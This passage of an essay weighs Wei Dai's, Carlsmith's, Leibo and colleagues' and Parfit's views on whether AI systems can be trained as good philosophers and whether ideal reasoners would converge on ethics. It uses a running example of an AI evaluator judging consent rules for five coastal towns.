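Wei Dai argues that people understand the method of science much better than that of philosophy, and he thinks that understanding philosophical reasoning may take decades. If he is right, success in training AI scientists is weak evidence that the same training will produce good AI philosophers. People training an AI scientist know roughly what to reward, such as predictions that come true and experiments that others can repeat. For philosophy, they might reward clarity, consistency and replies to objections, but a mistaken theory can have all of these. A debate between two models may not help either, because if both make the same mistaken assumption about consent, neither will challenge it.

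Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on answering many philosophical questions well, but he thinks that for now people just need to take the next few steps well. They don't yet need the answers, or even to know what procedure would produce them. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, he says, and the mistakes can be harmful, but most of them don't send the world permanently down the wrong path.

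Carlsmith has the better argument for a single season's trial, because if Alice is wrong about the advisers, the towns may suffer for a year, but someone can change the rule before the next trial. Dai's worry is stronger when a verdict lasts. Suppose the company uses one AI judge for every reef for twenty years, and the judge always counts a tailored vote as consent. Young residents may learn what consent means from its decisions, and by the end of the twenty years few people may see anything to correct. An evaluator whose standard might be wrong in ways nobody can yet detect should therefore have a limited term, and people who learned the concept from it should not review its verdicts.

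### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

The choice between Alice and Ben would matter less if both would reach the same standard after enough thought, because each would then be an imperfect guide to the same answer. Carlsmith finds such convergence more plausible for some subjects than others. He thinks even alien species might adopt similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because the technology will either cause harm or not. In ethics, he thinks the answer people reach may depend heavily on human psychology, and people might reflect on their values in different ways.

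In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that many plans for making AI ethical rely on an unstated assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence, and they think it is doubtful and that designers don't need it. They would treat lasting disagreement as normal and manage it by fitting rules to their context, letting communities adapt them, revising them continually, and dividing authority among several bodies.

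The strongest reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people's present disagreements are a poor guide to what they would think under ideal conditions, which include knowing all the relevant facts, using the same concepts, understanding the arguments, and being free of distorting influences. He also thought that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. The history of slavery gives his argument some support, because many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved and many were making money from it.

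But the reply depends heavily on what counts as a distorting influence. If Alice and Ben still disagree after years of discussion, a believer in convergence can always say that one of them must be biased. Unless the bias can be identified independently of the disagreement, nothing could count against the claim. Leibo and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because even lasting disagreement among real people doesn't show that ideal reasoners would disagree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents often reached different conclusions from the same starting point, but they couldn't talk to one another. Neither side has shown what ideal reasoners would do. Leibo and colleagues offer better support for their claim that people can design institutions without knowing this.

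Carlsmith suggests letting AI models reflect on their ethical views, in safe conditions, to see what happens. The company could start one group of models from Alice's judgements and another from Ben's, let them reflect separately, and compare the results. If the groups reached the same views, that would be some evidence of convergence, but their shared training could also explain it. The company would learn more by using models from different developers with very different training data, though nearly all models have learned from much of the same text. If the groups still disagreed, someone who believes in convergence could say that they had not reflected for long enough.

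Even someone who was sure that ideal reasoners would agree about the towns would have little reason to prefer Alice's view to Ben's today, because the answer they reached might be hers, his, or neither. Belief in convergence mainly affects how much further discussion is worthwhile. Another month of argument should make a mistake less likely if Alice and Ben are approaching the same answer. Otherwise, it may only help each of them understand why the other disagrees, which could still lead to a compromise.

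If Leibo and colleagues are right, the company should be less eager to find one evaluator for all five towns. One town might ban personalised advice before a vote, while another might welcome it because its residents are too busy to read a long report. The company could respect both choices by offering advisers only in the second town, and each town could change its rule after a season. This works as long as each town decides only about itself. If spray from the second town's waters drifts into the first town's fishing grounds, they will need a common rule, and at least one may have to accept a standard it would not have chosen.
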